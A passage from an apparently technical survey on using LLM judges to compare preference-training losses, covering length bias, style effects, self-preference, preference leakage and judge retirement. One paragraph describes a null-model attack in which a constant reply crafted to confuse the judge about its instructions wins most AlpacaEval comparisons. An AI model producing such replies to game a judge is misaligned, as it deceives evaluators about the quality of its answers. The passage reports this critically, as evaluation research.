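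The errors reported for length-controlled win rates are also probably too small. For IPO on Mistral 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues give an error of 0.06 points for the length-controlled rate and 1.29 for the raw rate, although both come from the same 805 verdicts. The smaller figure probably measures only how much the regression's predictions vary from prompt to prompt. If the regression predicted 24.5% for every prompt, that figure would be zero, yet $\theta_m$ would still depend on which prompts were in the benchmark. The true sampling error is probably close to that of the raw win rate. Lengths explain some of the variation in verdicts, which could reduce the error somewhat, but not by a factor of 20.

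### Which losses gain from length

DPO, IPO and KTO score an answer by summing over its tokens, so raising the log-probability of every token by 0.01 adds 3 to the score of a 300-token answer but 1.5 to that of a 150-token answer. SimPO and ORPO start from the per-token average, which rises by 0.01 for both. If the chosen answers in the data tend to be longer, summing should strengthen the push towards long answers. Length normalisation produced shorter answers in the *RainbowPO* experiments, which fits this argument.

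The experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues don't show such a clear pattern. Each pair in the table compares a method that normalises by length with one that doesn't. ORPO is used here without its SFT term.

| Model and training data | Method | Normalises by length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback only | DPO | No | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback only | ORPO | Yes | 17.8 | 24.1 |
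| Llama 8B, UltraChat then UltraFeedback | IPO | No | 24.4 | 28.2 |
| Llama 8B, UltraChat then UltraFeedback | SimPO | Yes | 25.6 | 27.7 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraChat then UltraFeedback | IPO | No | 21.8 | 24.5 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraChat then UltraFeedback | SimPO | Yes | 23.3 | 23.1 |

In all three pairs, length control changes which method is ahead. It helps ORPO more than DPO, as expected from the argument about summing, but it helps IPO more than SimPO, which contradicts that argument. A model trained with a length-normalised loss can still learn from the data that long answers win, and the learning rate and $\beta$ affect how strongly it does so. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone which method a length-biased judge would favour. The leads are all small enough to be noise, so the choice between raw and length-controlled scores can decide the winner in such close comparisons.

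### Style, correctness and constant answers

To test what else affects a judge's verdict, Feuer and colleagues asked judges to rate answers overall and on five criteria. Most of the answers came from versions of Llama 3 8B with different post-training. Averaged over four judge models, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

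These correlations don't prove that style determines the verdict. The judge gives all its ratings together, so a good overall impression could also raise the style rating. A second experiment is more informative because it changed the answers. Feuer and colleagues made one kind of change at a time to all the answers from their best-scoring model, which had been trained with DPO, and had GPT-4o mini judge the results.

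| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

If the same proportions held for a model with a win rate of 25%, a serious factual error in every answer would lower that rate by only about 3 points. That is close to the gap between the pairwise and pointwise methods in the 8B chat results. A training method that makes answers slightly more polished could outscore one that makes them more accurate. The sarcasm result is less worrying, since most users would also dislike sarcastic answers.

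Judges also have trouble recognising correct answers to hard questions. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judging instructions scored between 50.65% and 75.00% depending on the part of the test, while guessing would score about 50%. Zheng and colleagues found that a wrong answer could mislead GPT-4 even on a maths problem it could solve by itself. In 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer 14 times, but only 3 times when it also had a reference solution.

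Li and colleagues extended length control to other features of style by adding terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with style control. The method works for features that a program can count, but tone and apparent confidence are harder to measure.

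Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed the most extreme failure in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, where they submitted a "null model" that gives the same reply to every prompt. Constant replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of AlpacaEval comparisons. A reply designed to confuse the judge about the layout of its instructions got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate was 76.9%, so length control raised its score by rewarding the reply for being short. Ordinary preference training is very unlikely to produce such a reply, and the result has little bearing on the ranking of DPO, KTO and ORPO. But it shows that a high score doesn't prove a model's answers are useful unless someone has also read a sample of them.

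### When the judge and the labels come from the same model

Judges may also favour their own answers. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human voters gave it, and an early Claude model gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish a general bias.

Dubois and colleagues compared three judges on the same models and found that the order of the models stayed the same but the gaps between them changed. Mistral Large led an older GPT-4 by 2.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, by 7.7 with Claude 3 Opus and by 11.2 with Mistral Large itself. So when models differ a lot, their ranking can be stable across judges even though the size of a lead depends heavily on the judge. Leads between preference methods are often smaller than these differences between judges.

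Comparisons of losses rarely include the judge among the tested models, but its preferences can still affect the results through the training data. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, the dataset behind many of the experiments here, and a later version of GPT-4 is the judge in AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Researchers call this kind of overlap preference leakage. If GPT-4 rates numbered lists higher than people do, training on its labels teaches a model to write lists, and the judge then gives them higher scores. A high score may show that a method has learned GPT-4's preferences especially well.

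A judge that agrees with the labeller is the right one for testing which loss learns most from a given set of labels, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment with relabelled summaries. It becomes a problem when researchers conclude that a method produces answers people would prefer, because a loss that follows every quirk in the labels could beat one that ignores some of them, even if users would see no improvement. KTO may be at a disadvantage here because it largely ignores answers whose scores contradict their labels.

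Some of the earlier results suggest that shared taste doesn't explain everything. Pairwise methods also beat pointwise methods with a judge from another developer (Kimi K2.5) and, at 14B, on maths problems that need no judge. But the order of KTO and DPO in *RainbowPO* changed with the judge, so a difference of that size may depend on the judge's taste.

A different judge can still overlap with another part of the evaluation, such as the reference answers. Janiak and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 70B as their judge partly because it was much larger than the models under test and had been trained on more data. They also used it to write the reference answers for two of their safety datasets, and people then checked and corrected those answers. On these datasets, Llama compared each model's answers with edited versions of Llama's own. Any preference for its own writing would lower every method's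 score, but least for a method whose style resembled Llama's.

### The case for using judges

Despite these weaknesses, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time in a study by Zheng and colleagues, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also argue that conventional tests such as MMLU can't distinguish well between a chat model and the base model it came from, although users strongly prefer the chat model. A judge can measure this difference. *RainbowPO* notes that AlpacaEval's developers checked their judging procedure against 20,000 human annotations.

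Judges' rankings of whole models are close to those of human voters. Dubois and colleagues report that length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Li and colleagues, using 20 models, found a correlation of 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.93 for Arena-Hard. They highlight 98.6% agreement for Arena-Hard, but that figure is for judge verdicts and human votes that have both been adjusted for style. Without the adjustment, agreement with the general Chatbot Arena ranking is 90.9% on their measure.

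These correlations don't carry over to comparisons of losses. Models are easy to rank correctly when some are far better than others, and the correlation usually falls as the models become more alike. Eight models trained from one checkpoint with different losses are about as alike as models in a benchmark get, so a judge that always places GPT-4 far above Llama 2 could still be unable to rank DPO and KTO reliably.

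The strongest argument for judge models is their low cost. Li and colleagues estimate that evaluating a model costs about $10 on AlpacaEval and $20 on Arena-Hard. A sweep with 24 settings for each of eight methods produces 192 models and about 155,000 AlpacaEval comparisons. A judge model would make these comparisons for about $2,000, while collecting that many human verdicts would be slow and far more expensive. One judge can also evaluate every model with the same instructions, whereas a panel of human raters changes over time.

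Some biases are easy to reduce. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and in most of the other cases it favoured whichever answer came first. Arena-Hard balances this out by using both orders, and random ordering does so on average. Using more than one judge also helps. By combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Li and colleagues raised the correlation with human rankings from 0.93 to 0.97 and reduced GPT-4 Turbo's slight preference for OpenAI's models.

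### What happens when a judge is retired

A judge's results can be repeated only while people can still run the judge. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, as their standard judge. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives its shutdown date as 26 March 2026. The page also lists it in a later group with a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, but a user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Deprecation notice* noted that it was already unavailable. Arena-Hard's baseline model was shut down on the same day in March, which matters less because its answers can be stored and reused.

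The judge may have changed earlier for researchers who used Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft planned to start upgrading gpt-4-1106-preview to a version of GPT-4o no sooner than 10 March 2025. Scores obtained there after that date could come from a different judge, even if the researchers hadn't changed their code.

OpenAI suggested GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 as replacements for the retired model, but it has scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for shutdown on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 for 14 January 2027. The version of GPT-4o that Gorbatovski and colleagues used to judge the summaries is scheduled for shutdown on the same day as GPT-4.1.

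Researchers therefore can't simply add scores from a new judge to an old table. This is a particular problem for MT-Bench, because its 1-to-10 grades depend on how strict the judge is. With Kimi K2.5 as the judge, the best 8B model of Gorbatovski and colleagues scored about two points lower than the best Mistral 7B model that Saeidi and colleagues had trained on the same preference data. The models also differ, but a stricter judge is the most likely reason for most of the gap.

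If the old answers are available, researchers can still make a fair comparison by having one new judge assess the old and new answers together. For length-controlled scores, they also have to refit the regression, since its coefficients describe the old judge. This is a good reason to publish a model's answers along with its score.

A judge with downloadable weights avoids the problem, because anyone who keeps a copy can run it indefinitely. But when Li and colleagues used Llama 3 70B as the judge for Arena-Hard, the rank correlation with human voters was 0.71, compared with 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo. Newer open models may do better, but researchers would have to check them against human verdicts, ideally on models as similar to each other as the ones they want to compare.
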